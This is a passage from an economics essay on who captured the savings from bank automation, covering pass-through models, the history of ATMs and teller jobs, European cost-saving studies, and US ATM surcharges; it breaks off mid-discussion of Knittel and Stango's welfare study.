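# Who captured the gains when banks automated customer service

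## How a bank's savings can reach customers, workers or shareholders

Retail banks handle many small, repetitive requests, such as withdrawals, deposits, balance enquiries and transfers. Until the 1970s, branch tellers did most of this work. Since then, banks have gradually moved it to cash machines (ATMs), automated phone menus, websites, mobile apps, chatbots and AI voice bots. Each of these is a channel, a way for customers to reach the bank. Banks adopted each one at least partly because they expected it to lower their cost to serve, which is what a bank spends on handling one customer's transactions and enquiries over a period.

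The changes reported in the FDIC's *First Quarter 2026 Quarterly Banking Profile* (2026), from the agency that insures US deposits, imply that insured banks spent around $160 billion on pay, premises, technology and other running costs that quarter. Cutting those costs by 1% would save about $1.6 billion a quarter.

Economists call the final division of a gain its incidence, a term from the study of taxes. Shops may pass a tax on to shoppers through higher prices, and a bank's savings may likewise end up with someone else. Weyl and Fabinger (2013), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, showed that those who first receive a gain can differ from those who finally keep it even in markets with only a few firms, as is usual in banking.

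### The possible recipients

Customers can gain from lower prices. They can also gain when prices stay the same, because a machine that works at midnight can save them a lunch-hour trip. Consumer surplus, which is the most customers would pay for a service minus what they do pay, includes both gains. Someone who would pay $3 to avoid a queue and can now avoid it for free is $3 better off, even though the bank's prices have not changed.

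Workers may get higher pay, more jobs if cheaper service lets a bank expand, or better tasks if automation removes the dull ones. They can also lose in each of these ways. Although a bank has no obvious reason to share its savings with staff, firms with unusually high profits often pay more for the same work, which economists call rent sharing. Williams (2015), in *Firm-level determinants of wages and productivity*, illustrates it with the economist Richard Thaler's story of a secretary who left his department after a few months for a secretary's job at IBM, which paid far more than other local employers.

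Banks seem to have shared profits with their staff while regulation sheltered them from competition. Black and Strahan (2001), in *The Division of Spoils*, found that after US states lifted their limits on bank expansion, men's wages in banking fell by about 12% and women's by 3%, which suggests that banks had been sharing profits mainly with men. If so, workers and customers are partly rivals for a saving, because competition that lowers prices also shrinks the extra profit that staff could share. By contrast, Philippon and Reshef (2012), in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, found that finance workers earned no more than similarly educated workers elsewhere until 1990, but 50% more by 2006. These figures cover the whole industry, however, and its average pay could have risen while pay at the bank counter fell.

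Shareholders receive whatever is left as profit. The companies that supply the machines and software also take a share, since a bank has to pay for its new equipment before it saves anything.

Some of what a bank saves may come from shifting work and time onto its customers. A customer who enters her own transfer does work that a clerk was once paid to do. A caller who waits twenty minutes gives up time so that the bank can employ fewer people, and a customer whose payment goes astray may spend an afternoon putting it right. None of this appears in the bank's accounts. Oxera's *If you don't know, you can pass* (2019) treats a cut in quality at an unchanged price as a rise in the "effective price", and the same reasoning applies to a longer wait on the phone. The shift doesn't always leave customers worse off, since many would rather tap a screen for ten seconds than visit a branch.

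### How banks charge

Households pay for banking through account fees, loan interest and the deposit spread, which is the gap between market interest rates and the rate a bank pays its depositors. Fees are the most visible of these charges, but they are probably the smaller part of what most households pay.

Savings accounts can pay very different rates. In July 2026 the average US savings account paid 0.38% a year, according to *National Rate* (2026), a FRED series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. In December, *Federal Reserve's Return To Rate Hikes Pushes High-Yield Savings Yields Back* (Prior, 2026) put high-yield accounts at close to 4.4%. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its rate by a quarter of a point in between, which explains very little of the gap. On a balance of $5,000, the average account would pay $19 a year and the high-yield account about $220. A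 saver who stays in the average account gives up roughly $200 a year, a loss that does not appear on the bank statement.

For the industry as a whole, interest matters more than fees. US banks' net interest margin (interest income minus interest costs, as a share of interest-earning assets) was 3.31% in early 2026, according to American Banker's *Bank earnings rise in Q1, though margins tightened* (2026). Going by the FDIC figures, their net interest income was about twice all their other income, which itself includes much besides charges on ordinary accounts.

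Banks set several prices, so no single one shows who is getting a good deal. *Comparison of Average Savings, Deposits and Loan Rates at Credit Unions* (2025), from the NCUA, which regulates US credit unions (lenders owned by their members), gives average rates for late December 2025. Banks paid more than credit unions on regular savings (0.32% against 0.19%) but less on one-year certificates of deposit (2.29% against 2.95%), and they charged more on a classic credit card (15.27% against 12.58%). Over time, a single bank may also pass on a saving through one price and recover it through another.

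A "free" service can hide who gains from automation. Suppose a bank's app cuts the cost of serving an account by $12 a year, and the account carried no fee before or after. The bank passes that saving on to the customer in its prices only if it pays more on her deposit, or charges less for her loan, than it otherwise would have. On a $5,000 deposit, $12 a year is 0.24 of a percentage point. The quarter-point rate rise in September 2026 would by itself have widened the spread on that balance by $12.50 a year at any bank that did not change its savings rate.

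Drechsler, Savov and Schnabl show in *The Deposits Channel of Monetary Policy* that when the central bank's rate rises, banks widen the deposit spread, the gap between that rate and the rate they pay depositors, and widen it more where a few banks dominate the local market. The three economists' companion study, *Banking on Deposits*, argues that banks must bear large operating costs to keep this power over depositors. Part of the spread therefore pays for service, and a bank that automates the service can keep the spread where it is.

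### How much of a saving reaches the price

Pass-through is the share of a cost change that reaches customers as a change in price. A simple model shows what it depends on. Suppose that *n* equally efficient banks offer identical accounts. Let *P* be the full yearly price of an account, lost interest included, and *Q* the total number of accounts. Demand is a straight line:

*P* = *a* − *bQ*

Here *a* is the price at which nobody would want an account, and *b* is how far the price must fall to attract one more customer. Bank *i* serves *q*ᵢ accounts at a cost of *c*ᵢ each per year. The banks compete on quantity, with each one deciding how many accounts to serve while taking its rivals' numbers as given.

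One more account brings the bank *P* and costs it *c*ᵢ. It also pushes the price down by *b* on all the accounts the bank already has. The bank stops expanding when the two effects balance:

*P* − *c*ᵢ = *bq*ᵢ

Adding this up over all *n* banks gives *nP* − *C* = *bQ*, where *C* is the sum of the banks' costs per account. The demand line says that *bQ* is the same as *a* − *P*. Substituting and rearranging:

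*P* = (*a* + *C*) / (*n* + 1)

If all *n* banks save an amount *s* per account, *C* falls by *ns* and the price falls by *n*/(*n* + 1) of *s*. If only one bank saves *s*, the price falls by 1/(*n* + 1) of *s*. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for the UK's then competition authority, derives the same two fractions in a more general way.

If all four banks in a market save $12 per account, the price falls by four fifths of that saving, or $9.60. If only one bank saves $12, the price falls by one fifth of it, or $2.40.

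| Number of banks | Price cut if all save $12 | Price cut if one saves $12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| 2 | $8.00 | $4.00 |
| 4 | $9.60 | $2.40 |
| 10 | $10.91 | $1.09 |

Even a monopolist passes on half. More interesting, I would say, is what happens when the four banks adopt the technology one after another.

The price falls by $2.40 each time a bank automates. The first bank to do so earns $9.60 more per account while it is alone, but only $2.40 more once all four have automated. A bank that never automates earns $7.20 less per account once the other three have. Shareholders therefore gain most before rivals catch up, and a bank may have to automate just to limit its losses.

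Who pays for the supplier's share depends on how it charges. If a software company charges each bank $3 per account per year, the net saving is $9, of which customers get $7.20 and the banks $1.80. A flat yearly licence doesn't change the cost of one more account, so the price falls by the full $9.60 and shareholders pay for the licence. If the licence worked out at $3 per account, the four banks would end up 60 cents per account worse off than before any of them automated, leaving aside the extra accounts that a lower price attracts.

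These fractions are a better guide to direction than to size because they assume straight-line demand, and other demand shapes give other answers. In an example from RBB Economics, a monopolist's customers have a price sensitivity that keeps the price at twice the cost, so a $1 change in cost moves the price by $2. According to *Does competition increase pass-through?*, stronger competition lowers pass-through if each extra account costs even modestly more to serve than the last. RBB Economics found some empirical support for the idea that savings across an industry reach prices more fully than one firm's savings do, but no clear evidence on how large the difference is.

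The model also assumes a single price that everybody knows, but banks' savings rates in 2026 differ by a factor of more than ten. It assumes that customers move freely, but many don't, because changing banks takes effort. Albertazzi, Faber and colleagues argue that when euro-area interest rates rose in 2022–2024, the savers who cared most about rates moved their money elsewhere, which left banks with more power over those who stayed. The model also holds quality fixed. If the $12 saving means that each customer spends an extra half hour a year on the phone, and she values her time at $20 an hour, she loses $10 worth of time and gains $9.60.

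### Why the record is hard to read

In the United States, the best-documented case, Congress and the states changed the rules of bank competition as the first of the new machines spread.

From 1933, federal law barred interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, and had the Federal Reserve cap savings rates under Regulation Q. The caps mattered little until market rates rose well above them in the late 1960s. Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) describes how banks then competed in other ways, such as providing check-writing below cost and giving away toasters and umbrellas. Congress voted in 1980 to phase out the caps on savings by 1986, and in 1982 it let banks offer accounts at market rates immediately. The ban on demand-deposit interest lasted until 2011, but after 1980 it affected only businesses.

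A bank already paying the maximum legal deposit rate in 1978 could not pass on cost savings by raising that rate. Once the caps were removed, it could, and it had less reason to offer free services. Any rise in account fees in the 1980s is therefore hard to interpret. Banks may have been keeping the savings from their machines, or they may have been charging openly for services they had previously provided in place of interest.

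The limits on branching were removed over roughly the same years. In 1975 only fourteen states let banks open branches statewide, and none let an out-of-state banking group buy a local bank. By the end of 1992 all but three states allowed statewide branching, and all but Hawaii let outside groups buy local banks. The Riegle-Neal Act, which President Clinton signed in September 1994, completed the process nationally. According to Medley's *Riegle-Neal Interstate Banking and Branching Efficiency Act of 1994*, the law opened every state to acquisitions by outside groups from September 1995 and let groups merge their branches across state lines from June 1997.

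States lifted their limits on bank branching at different times. *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* (Jayaratne and Strahan, 1997) uses this to compare bank costs and loan rates with and without the limits over 1978–1992, adjusting for the national business cycle and for lasting differences between states. Statewide branching lowered operating costs from 3.5% to 3.3% of assets and loan losses from 1.2% to 0.6% of loans. The average loan rate fell from 11.5% to 11.1%, and Jayaratne and Strahan conclude that most of the saving, perhaps all of it, went to customers. This is good evidence that a bank's lower costs can reach the public, but because customers gained through loan rates, anyone who looked only at account fees would have missed it.

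Cash machines may also have helped bring about deregulation. Jayaratne and Strahan cite an argument that cash machines and money market funds had already exposed local banks to more competition, so the old limits protected these banks less and they had less reason to lobby for them. If so, some of the gain from deregulation is indirectly due to cash machines. The effects of technology and deregulation are also hard to separate in the 1990s. Dick (2003), in *Nationwide Branching and its Impact on Market Structure, Quality and Bank Performance*, found that a significant part of the improvement in bank service in that decade came from nationwide branching.

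Comparing banks that automated with banks that didn't avoids some of this difficulty, but it can miss gains to customers. When one of the four banks in the example automates, the price falls by $2.40 at all four. A researcher who compared the automated bank's price with its rivals' would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that customers had gained nothing.

### The technologies in order

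The dates are approximate and mark when banks began to use each technology widely, except where a first use is given.

- Cash machines: first use in London in 1967, with wide use in the United States from the late 1970s.
- Telephone banking and automated phone menus, also called interactive voice response (IVR): 1980s and 1990s.
- Online banking through a website: from the mid-1990s.
- Mobile banking apps: from the late 2000s.
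- Chatbots: from the late 2010s.
- Generative AI, which composes its own replies, in chat and voice bots: from 2023.

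## Cash machines and bank tellers' jobs, 1970 to 2010

Cash machines took over bank tellers' most common tasks, paying out cash and taking deposits, yet the United States had more tellers in 2010 than in 1970. The best-known explanation comes from the economist James Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015), a short article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine.

According to Bessen, once a machine handles routine withdrawals and deposits, a branch can serve the same customers with fewer tellers, which makes it cheaper to run. Banks that want a bigger share of the market, he argues, then open branches in districts that could not support one before. He reports that the average urban branch went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%.

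His second reason is that tellers had always done some things a machine could not, such as getting to know small-business owners, and these became a larger part of the job as cash handling shrank. Banks came to value tellers for their ability to sell profitable products to customers they knew.

Bessen's figures imply that urban branches together employed about 7% fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988. Tellers per branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of branches rose by 43% (1.43 × 13/20 = 0.93). If the national total held steady over those years, either teller employment elsewhere grew enough to make up the difference or one of the figures is inaccurate.

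### Counting machines and tellers

Bessen took his teller numbers from census records and a government survey of employers, and his machine numbers from the Bank for International Settlements. Other sources cover particular years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1986) put the number of US cash machines at about 2,000 in 1973 and almost 60,000 in 1984. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), a blog post on Bessen's article, gives about 100,000 for 1990. Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) counts both machines and tellers for 1985 and 2002, and the University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* counts tellers for 1970 and 2010. The trade paper American Banker's *Tellers Are Moving Out of Their Cage*, from about 1996, gives a count by the American Bankers Association.

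| Year | Cash machines | Tellers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | – | under 300,000 | University of Michigan |
| 1973 | 2,000 | – | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 1985 | 60,000 | 500,000 | Econlife |
| 1990 | 100,000 | – | Conversable Economist |
| 1995 | – | 443,000 | American Banker |
| 2002 | 352,000 | 527,000 | Econlife |
| 2010 | – | about 600,000 | University of Michigan |

These counts come from different surveys, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, teller numbers seem to have grown fastest between 1970 and 1985, when the country had few cash machines for most of the period. The bankers' association then recorded a 12% fall in tellers over the decade to 1995, while cash machine transactions doubled. By 2002, teller numbers had recovered to about their 1985 level.

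FRED's *Employed full time*, a consistent series for the last ten years of the period, shows 274,000 tellers in 2000 and 332,000 in 2010, excluding part-timers. That is growth of just under 2% a year. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, found about the same rate after 2000 when he measured tellers by hours worked. But full-time numbers hardly moved between 2000 and 2003. Nearly all the growth came in the next four years, during the housing boom, when banks had other reasons to hire.

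### Employees, not tellers

Bessen's figures for staff per branch almost certainly come from *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (Hannan and Hanweck, 2008), a Federal Reserve paper with the same numbers for the same years and the same kind of market. Hannan and Hanweck, however, counted all branch employees, including managers and loan officers. They started from census counts of bank offices in size bands (1 to 4 employees, 5 to 9 and so on), used the midpoint of each band, and left out offices with 100 or more staff, assuming these were not ordinary branches. For the average urban market, this gave about 20 employees per branch in 1988, 16 in 1994 and a little over 13 in 2004.

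An ordinary branch is unlikely ever to have had twenty tellers. Radecki (1997), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, assumed that a traditional branch had the equivalent of twelve full-time staff of all kinds. Tellers' share of the seven jobs that disappeared from the average branch may have been larger or smaller than their share of its staff.

It is also unclear how many of those jobs the cash machine removed, because banks were buying other equipment at the same time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics described a bank whose tellers became about 20% more productive once they could look up accounts on a screen. At another bank, three tellers had spent five hours a day counting one large customer's deposit. After the bank bought a small computer and automatic counters, one teller did it in an hour, with half an hour's help from a second. Hannan and Hanweck thought that technology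 explained most of the shrinking. They listed cash machines alongside better coordination between branches and the new, very small branches inside supermarkets, but could not measure any of these directly.

### Why banks opened more branches

Part of the growth in commercial bank branches came from takeovers of existing branches. Savings associations, which specialised in home loans, lost many of their branches in these years, and commercial banks took over some of them. Commercial bank branches increased by 39% between 1988 and 2006, but Hannan and Hanweck found that the branches of banks and savings associations together increased by only 12%. A teller whose savings association was sold to a bank would be counted as working at an additional bank branch, even though the job was not new.

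Banks were also opening branches quickly before cash machines had much effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics described "tremendous growth" in the number of branches during the 1960s and 1970s. Legal caps on deposit interest probably encouraged this, since banks that could not offer better rates could use closer branches to attract depositors.

Deregulation then let banks open branches where state law had stopped them. Hannan and Hanweck followed more than 2,000 local markets from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between markets and for nationwide changes in each year. When a state allowed banks to branch anywhere within it, the number of branches rose by about 10% in urban markets and 5% in rural ones. The urban increase is roughly a quarter of Bessen's 43% growth, but a much larger share of the 12% growth in all branches, and it applies only where the law changed during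 those years. The estimate also leaves out the opening of state borders to banks in the 1990s, which is hard to separate from other national trends because it happened almost everywhere at nearly the same time.

Growth in population and income was probably the main reason the number of bank branches rose. In the urban markets that Hannan and Hanweck studied, a 10% rise in population was associated with 7% more branches, and a 10% rise in income per head with 6% more. Between 1988 and 2005, the US population grew by 21% and real disposable income by nearly 66%, or about 37% per head. These figures imply that population and income growth alone would have increased the number of branches by about 38%.

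This calculation is rough because it applies differences between local markets to a national trend. But the predicted growth is about three times the actual 12%, so cheaper branches aren't needed to explain the growth. Something held branch numbers down, and the obvious candidates are mergers, the failure of many savings associations, and falling interest rates, which made deposits less profitable to collect. Cash machines may also have contributed, since customers who could get cash at a supermarket had less need of a branch. *Did Local Factors Contribute to the Decline in Bank Branches?* (2019), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, also attributes the spread of branches before the financial crisis to growing local demand.

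Some evidence does support Bessen's mechanism. In markets where the number of branches grew faster than average, staff per branch also fell faster than average. Hannan and Hanweck suggest that banks may want more branches once each one needs fewer people, but they do not claim to show which change caused the other. New branches may also have been smaller than old ones. A better test would compare places that got cash machines early with similar places that got them late.

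### Teller numbers without the machines

Even if the number of tellers had stayed level, the machines could still have reduced teller employment, because the number might have grown without them. The size of the reduction depends on how much of the fall in staffing the machines caused and how much of the branch growth would have happened anyway, and nobody has measured either well.

Suppose that the machines caused half of the fall in tellers per branch in Bessen's urban figures, and half of the 43% growth in branches. Without them, the average branch would have had 16.5 tellers in 2004, and the number of branches would have grown by 21.5%. There would then have been 100 tellers in 2004 for every 100 in 1988 (16.5/20 × 1.215). There were in fact 93, so under these assumptions the machines eliminated 7% of the jobs. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions.

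| Branch growth that would have happened anyway | Effect on teller jobs if machines caused all the fall in staffing | Effect if machines caused half of it |
|---|---|---|
| None of it | −7% | +13% |
| Half of it | −23% | −7% |
| All of it | −35% | −21% |

If the machines caused the whole fall in staffing, they reduced teller jobs even if they also caused every new branch. If they caused half of it, they would need to have caused about 70% of the new branches to leave the number of teller jobs unchanged. Population, income and deregulation seem to explain much of the branch growth, so a moderate loss of teller jobs looks more likely than a gain. The staffing figures cover all employees, not only tellers, so these percentages are best read as a guide to the direction of the effect. In 1986, the Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly judged that cash machines were slowing the growth of teller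 jobs.

Bank staff in general fared worse in the 1990s than the history of tellers' jobs suggests. Craig (1997), in *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?*, found that US bank employment peaked at about 1.5 million in 1989 and was more than 6% lower by 1996, although employers in the rest of the economy were hiring. Economists disagreed about the reason. Craig attributed the fall to technology, including check scanners, bookkeeping software and automated credit scoring as well as cash machines. He reached this conclusion by ruling out alternatives, noting that demand for banking was still growing and estimating that a merger cut jobs at the banks involved by only 1% or 2%. Morisi (1996), in *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology*, put more weight on bank failures and mergers and said only that cash machines may have contributed. Bessen also links the fall to the savings and loan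 crisis.

Craig also found that, in a typical year, between a fifth and a quarter of bank workers had left the industry by the following March, while the industry was shrinking by only about 1% a year. Banks could therefore cut staff largely by not replacing people who left. Only about 2% of the workers were unemployed when surveyed, but more than half of those had been out of work for at least 26 weeks. If this held for tellers too, the harm from automation fell heavily on a small number of people, and the total number of jobs would show very little of it.

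### Pay, hours and the move to selling

Tellers do not seem to have received much of the saving from cash machines as higher pay. In a survey of more than 700 banks reported by American Banker, base pay rose between 1989 and 1995 by 17.6% for head tellers, 18.8% for other full-time tellers and 21.7% for part-timers. Consumer prices rose by about 23% over the same period, so all three groups lost buying power. Tellers did about as well as other workers in a poor period for wages, since hourly pay for ordinary workers across the private sector rose by just under a fifth. Tellers' pay was also low, with junior full-time tellers earning between $14,000 and $16,000 in 1995, before incentives.

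This is one survey over a short period, but it fits Black and Strahan's evidence that banks had shared their profits mainly with men. Women held 72% of commercial bank jobs in 1984, so most tellers probably had little reason to expect a share of the savings from a new machine.

By the mid-1990s banks were hiring more tellers for part-time or peak-time work, to match staffing more closely to customer demand. A branch that replaces one full-time teller with two half-time ones adds a teller to the headcount but no hours of work. Headcounts therefore make the 1990s look better for tellers than total hours worked would.

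Tellers' work moved towards selling. American Banker describes KeyCorp, a Cleveland bank, preparing a sales training programme for the tellers in its 1,300 branches. Bank of Boston paid tellers a bonus for referring customers to other staff and trained some of them to open accounts. An executive there said the bank used to look for people who were good at sums, but now wanted people who were good with technology. Some banks replaced the word "teller" with titles such as "service associate", which probably made tellers harder to count.

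Whether this improved the job depended a good deal on the employer. Hunter, Bernhardt and colleagues (2001), in *It's Not Just the ATMs*, interviewed staff at two American banks between 1997 and 1999. Restructuring and new technology had raised the earnings of college-educated workers at both, but the banks chose different strategies for lower-skilled jobs, so tellers fared differently. Hunter and colleagues concluded that technology makes it possible to reorganise work, but managers decide how this affects jobs and pay.

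Autor, Levy and Murnane saw something similar inside a single large bank that began processing checks as digital images. Two departments used the same equipment, but managers split the remaining work into narrow jobs in one and combined several tasks into more complex jobs in the other.

Better jobs also did not necessarily go to the people who had held the old ones. Craig reports that professional occupations made up less than 10% of bank payrolls in 1975 and nearly twice that share by 1995. American Banker found college graduates taking teller jobs to get into management training. A teller with a high school diploma who left in 1990 would not have shared in the gains from more skilled, better-paid branch jobs.

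### The teller story in arguments about AI

People have used bank tellers as an example on both sides of the debate about machines and jobs. In 2011 President Obama mentioned cash machines as technology that let businesses manage with fewer workers, and Conversable Economist cited Bessen's data against that remark. After Bessen's article and book appeared in 2015, people mostly used the example to argue against Obama's view. David Oks's *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026) traces it from Bessen to the economists David Autor and Daron Acemoglu, then to bloggers, and to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who used it in 2017 to explain why he doubted predictions of mass job loss.

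Oks quotes Vice President J. D. Vance, who answered a question about AI by saying that the country has more tellers now than when the cash machine arrived and that they earn "pretty good wages relative to other folks in the economy". The claim about pay is wrong. Tellers' median pay was $43,030 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while the median for all US workers was already $49,500 a year earlier.

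Vance's claim about numbers is harder to judge. Oks says it is false and that the country has far fewer tellers than it did then. He is right that numbers fell steeply after 2010, as customers moved to mobile banking. But his figures, 332,000 in 2010 and 164,000 in 2022, cover only full-time tellers, and comparing them with a 1970 count of all tellers would exaggerate the fall. Oks also repeats the mistake about staffing, saying that tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13.

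Other writers have used the number of bank branches as a proxy for teller jobs. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* argues that branches and tellers had both survived the cash machine and the smartphone, and notes that the United States had 18% more branches in 2017 than in 2000. But FRED data show that the number of full-time tellers fell 24% over the same period.

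More careful versions allow for the later fall in teller jobs. Adam Schickling, in *Vanguard Chief Economist* (2026), a Fortune comment piece, says that teller jobs held steady until about 2010 because cheaper branches led banks to open more of them. He says the real disruption came when mobile banking removed the need to visit a branch. He thinks AI is still closer to the cash machine stage, because it automates tasks within jobs while the organisation around them stays much the same. Oks draws nearly the same distinction.

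Schickling does not mention that Americans were becoming richer and more numerous, or that states were lifting their limits on bank branches. Autor, in the passage that Oks quotes, does at least mention deregulation. These factors matter for the comparison with AI because an industry that automates part of a job will keep its workers only if demand for what they produce grows enough. In banking, much of that growth seems to have come from outside the technology. Someone who expects AI to follow the same path needs a reason beyond the teller example to think that demand will grow in the industry in question.

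Bessen was more cautious than many who cite him. His 2016 paper separates partial automation, which can raise or lower employment in an occupation, from complete automation, which always lowers it. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared mainly because of automation. He also warned that job growth from computers might not last, citing weaving as an example. Machines took over 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth during the 19th century, but the number of weavers rose until the 1920s because cheaper cloth sold in much larger quantities. Eventually people had most of the cloth they wanted, and further improvements to the looms reduced the number of weavers.

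## Cash machines, cost savings and fees

If cash machines held down the number of tellers, they should also have held down banks' costs. The best-known attempt to measure this is *Cost Savings from Electronic Payments and ATMs in Europe* (Humphrey, Willesson and colleagues, 2003), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper on banks in 12 European countries from 1987 to 1999. Over that period, the electronic share of non-cash payments rose from 43% to 79%, as people switched from checks and paper transfers to cards and electronic transfers. The number of cash machines grew from 49,000 to 205,000, while the number of branches hardly changed. Humphrey and colleagues estimated that by 1999 banks' yearly operating costs were $32 billion lower than they otherwise might have been, a saving equal to 0.38% of the countries' combined GDP.

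Banks in the 12 countries spent $162.9 billion on running costs, excluding interest, in 1987. By 1999, the number of non-cash payments had risen by 89%. Had costs grown at the same rate, they would have reached $307.7 billion. Banks actually spent $275.6 billion, which gives the saving of $32 billion.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that costs would have kept pace with payments. If they had grown as fast as bank assets instead, the saving would be $88.7 billion, which Humphrey and colleagues thought unlikely. Their own statistical model gives a much smaller saving. It relates running costs to the numbers of cash machines, branches and four kinds of payment, and implies that costs grow by only 9% when all six grow by 10%. Growth of 89% would then have taken costs to about $289 billion, reducing the saving to about $13 billion. But the projection leaves out inflation, which would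 have raised costs over the 12 years whatever the technology, so the true saving could be higher. Banks probably did save money, but the amount is very uncertain.

It is also unclear how much of the saving came from cash machines. An electronic payment cost a half to two-thirds less than a paper one, so the shift to electronic payments alone could account for a good deal of the saving. Humphrey and colleagues say their method cannot separate the two effects. *Effects of ATMs and Electronic Payments on Banking Costs* (Carbo Valverde, Humphrey and Lopez del Paso, 2003) estimated that the two changes together saved €5 billion in Spain between 1992 and 2000.

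Neither figure shows who received the money, because both estimate what banks spent, not what they charged or earned. Running costs were about a quarter of European banks' total costs, and most of the rest was interest. Humphrey and colleagues calculate that the fall in running costs could have lowered real prices by 7.8%, but only "if all the cost reduction was passed on". Part of the saving came from lower payrolls, and a salary that a bank no longer pays counts as a saving even if the former employee is out of work. The number of bank employees per 10,000 inhabitants fell in nine of the 12 countries, and by around half in Norway and Finland.

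### What one machine was worth to a bank

*Quantifying the Business Value of Information Technology* (Banker and Kauffman, 1989), a New York University working paper, looks more closely at where the money came from at one bank. It uses three months of 1986 records from a large commercial bank in south-eastern Pennsylvania, covering 87 branches and 78 cash machines.

Banker and Kauffman looked first for savings in teller labour and found no direct ones. Tellers at branches with a machine spent about 40% more time on each deposit than tellers elsewhere, although the difference was only weakly significant. Banker and Kauffman attributed this to customers taking simple deposits to the machine and leaving complicated ones for the teller. Branches with machines also handled more teller transactions, probably because the bank had put its machines in busy branches. Comparing the same branches before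 and after they got a machine would have settled whether the machines saved teller labour, but the bank did not have the data because of a recent restructuring.

Machines at branches handled more transactions than similar machines elsewhere. Banker and Kauffman estimated the labour saving by assuming that tellers would otherwise have handled the extra ones. For one suburban machine, these made up 4,687 of its 18,507 transactions in the quarter. At an assumed 90 cents each, they replaced $4,218 of teller labour. The bank would have saved that amount only if it had cut tellers' hours.

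The machine's value to the bank lay mostly elsewhere:

| Source of value | Dollars per quarter |
|---|---|
| Teller labour replaced | 4,218 |
| Fees from other banks whose customers used the machine | 1,724 |
| Extra checking deposits | 3,163 |
| Extra savings deposits | 28,430 |

Banker and Kauffman compared branches competing in the same districts and estimated that the machine raised this branch's share of local savings deposits from 11.4% to 15.0%, or about $3.3 million. The bank paid savers 5.25% when raising money elsewhere cost it 8.7%, so each extra dollar of savings was worth nearly three and a half cents a year. Most of the machine's value therefore came from this spread on the deposits of savers it attracted. The estimate for checking deposits was too imprecise to show whether the machine had any effect.

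Those savers came from neighbouring banks, so one bank's gain was largely its rivals' loss. Banker and Kauffman warned that such a high value was rare, since most of the bank's machines were in districts where competitors also had them. They added that it could quickly disappear if others installed machines nearby. As in the earlier example of four banks automating in turn, the shareholders' gain shrinks as rivals catch up, while customers keep the convenience.

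### Cash at any hour

A machine in an outside wall can pay out cash at night and on Sundays, when hardly any bank would have paid tellers to work. In the Pennsylvania records, machines open around the clock handled about 8% more transactions than machines with shorter hours, after Banker and Kauffman allowed for location, local income and passing traffic. But with only 78 machines, the true difference could have been anything from a quarter fewer transactions to a half more. Bank managers suggested that supermarket machines made up for lost overnight transactions during busy shopping hours.

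Counting transactions is a poor way to value longer hours. A customer who used to queue at lunchtime and now withdraws the same amount at nine in the evening makes no more withdrawals than before, but she no longer spends part of her lunch hour in line. If the machine saves her ten minutes twice a month and she values her time at $20 an hour, the time saved is worth $80 a year to her.

### Charging for the teller

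A bank saves on tellers only if customers stop using them, and some banks used prices to try to speed this up. In 1995 First Chicago, then one of the largest banks in the Midwest, introduced a $3 charge on some accounts for teller transactions that a machine could handle. The charge drew wide ridicule, and most banks kept teller service free.

A teller charge and a machine discount can be equally effective at getting customers to use the machine, but they divide the gain differently. A $3 discount gives customers who switch part of the bank's saving, whereas a $3 charge only lets them avoid a new fee and makes those who stay with the teller pay more than before. Banker and Kauffman assumed a cost of 90 cents for a teller transaction in 1986, or about $1.25 in 1995 prices. If First Chicago's costs were similar, its $3 charge was more than twice what the transaction cost the bank.

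Banks may not have needed such charges. Norwegian banks priced each kind of payment openly, and their customers moved quickly to electronic payments, but Dutch customers made a similar move without such pricing.

### Shared networks and the surcharge

When US banks introduced cash machines in 1969, each machine served only its own bank's customers. Banks then joined shared networks, and by the mid-1990s a card worked in nearly any machine in the country. When a customer used another bank's machine, her own bank paid the machine's owner an interchange fee, usually 30 to 60 cents, and paid the network a few cents for routing the request. Her bank might then charge her a "foreign fee".

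The two national networks, Plus and Cirrus, did not allow a machine's owner to charge the customer as well. About fifteen states overrode that rule, and the networks dropped it in April 1996. Most owners soon added a surcharge. The figures below come from *Incompatibility, Product Attributes and Consumer Welfare* (Knittel and Stango, 2004).

| Year | Cash machines | Banks that surcharged | Average surcharge | Transactions per machine per year |
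|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 109,000 | – | – | 77,500 |
| 1996 | 139,000 | 45% | $1.19 | 76,800 |
| 1998 | 187,000 | 78% | $1.20 | 60,000 |
| 1999 | 227,000 | 83% | $1.26 | 48,000 |

Surcharges made it worthwhile to put machines in quieter places. Knittel and Stango use an industry estimate that a machine cost about $1,200 a month to run. An owner who earned only the 40-cent interchange fee needed 3,000 withdrawals a month by other banks' customers to break even. Adding a $1.50 surcharge reduced that number to 631.

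The number of machines was already growing quickly before 1996, so the later rise does not prove that surcharges caused it. Better evidence comes from Iowa, which kept its ban on surcharges for longer. In *Incompatibility and Investment in ATM Networks*, Hannan and Borzekowski (2006) compared Iowa with neighbouring states when the ban ended. They found that ending the ban led to a substantial increase in the number of places where Iowa banks offered a machine.

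### Whether customers came out ahead

Customers paid more to use other banks' machines, but had more machines to choose from. Economists treat a surcharge as a form of incompatibility because it makes one bank's card less useful at another bank's machines.

Knittel and Stango tried to measure both effects on the same scale. They used about 9,300 observations, each covering one bank in one US county in one year between 1994 and 1999. They inferred how much customers would pay for access to machines by looking at how banks' shares of local deposits varied with their prices and with the number of machines. They counted the interest a customer gave up as part of the price of an account, which came to roughly $96 a year on a typical balance of $1,600.

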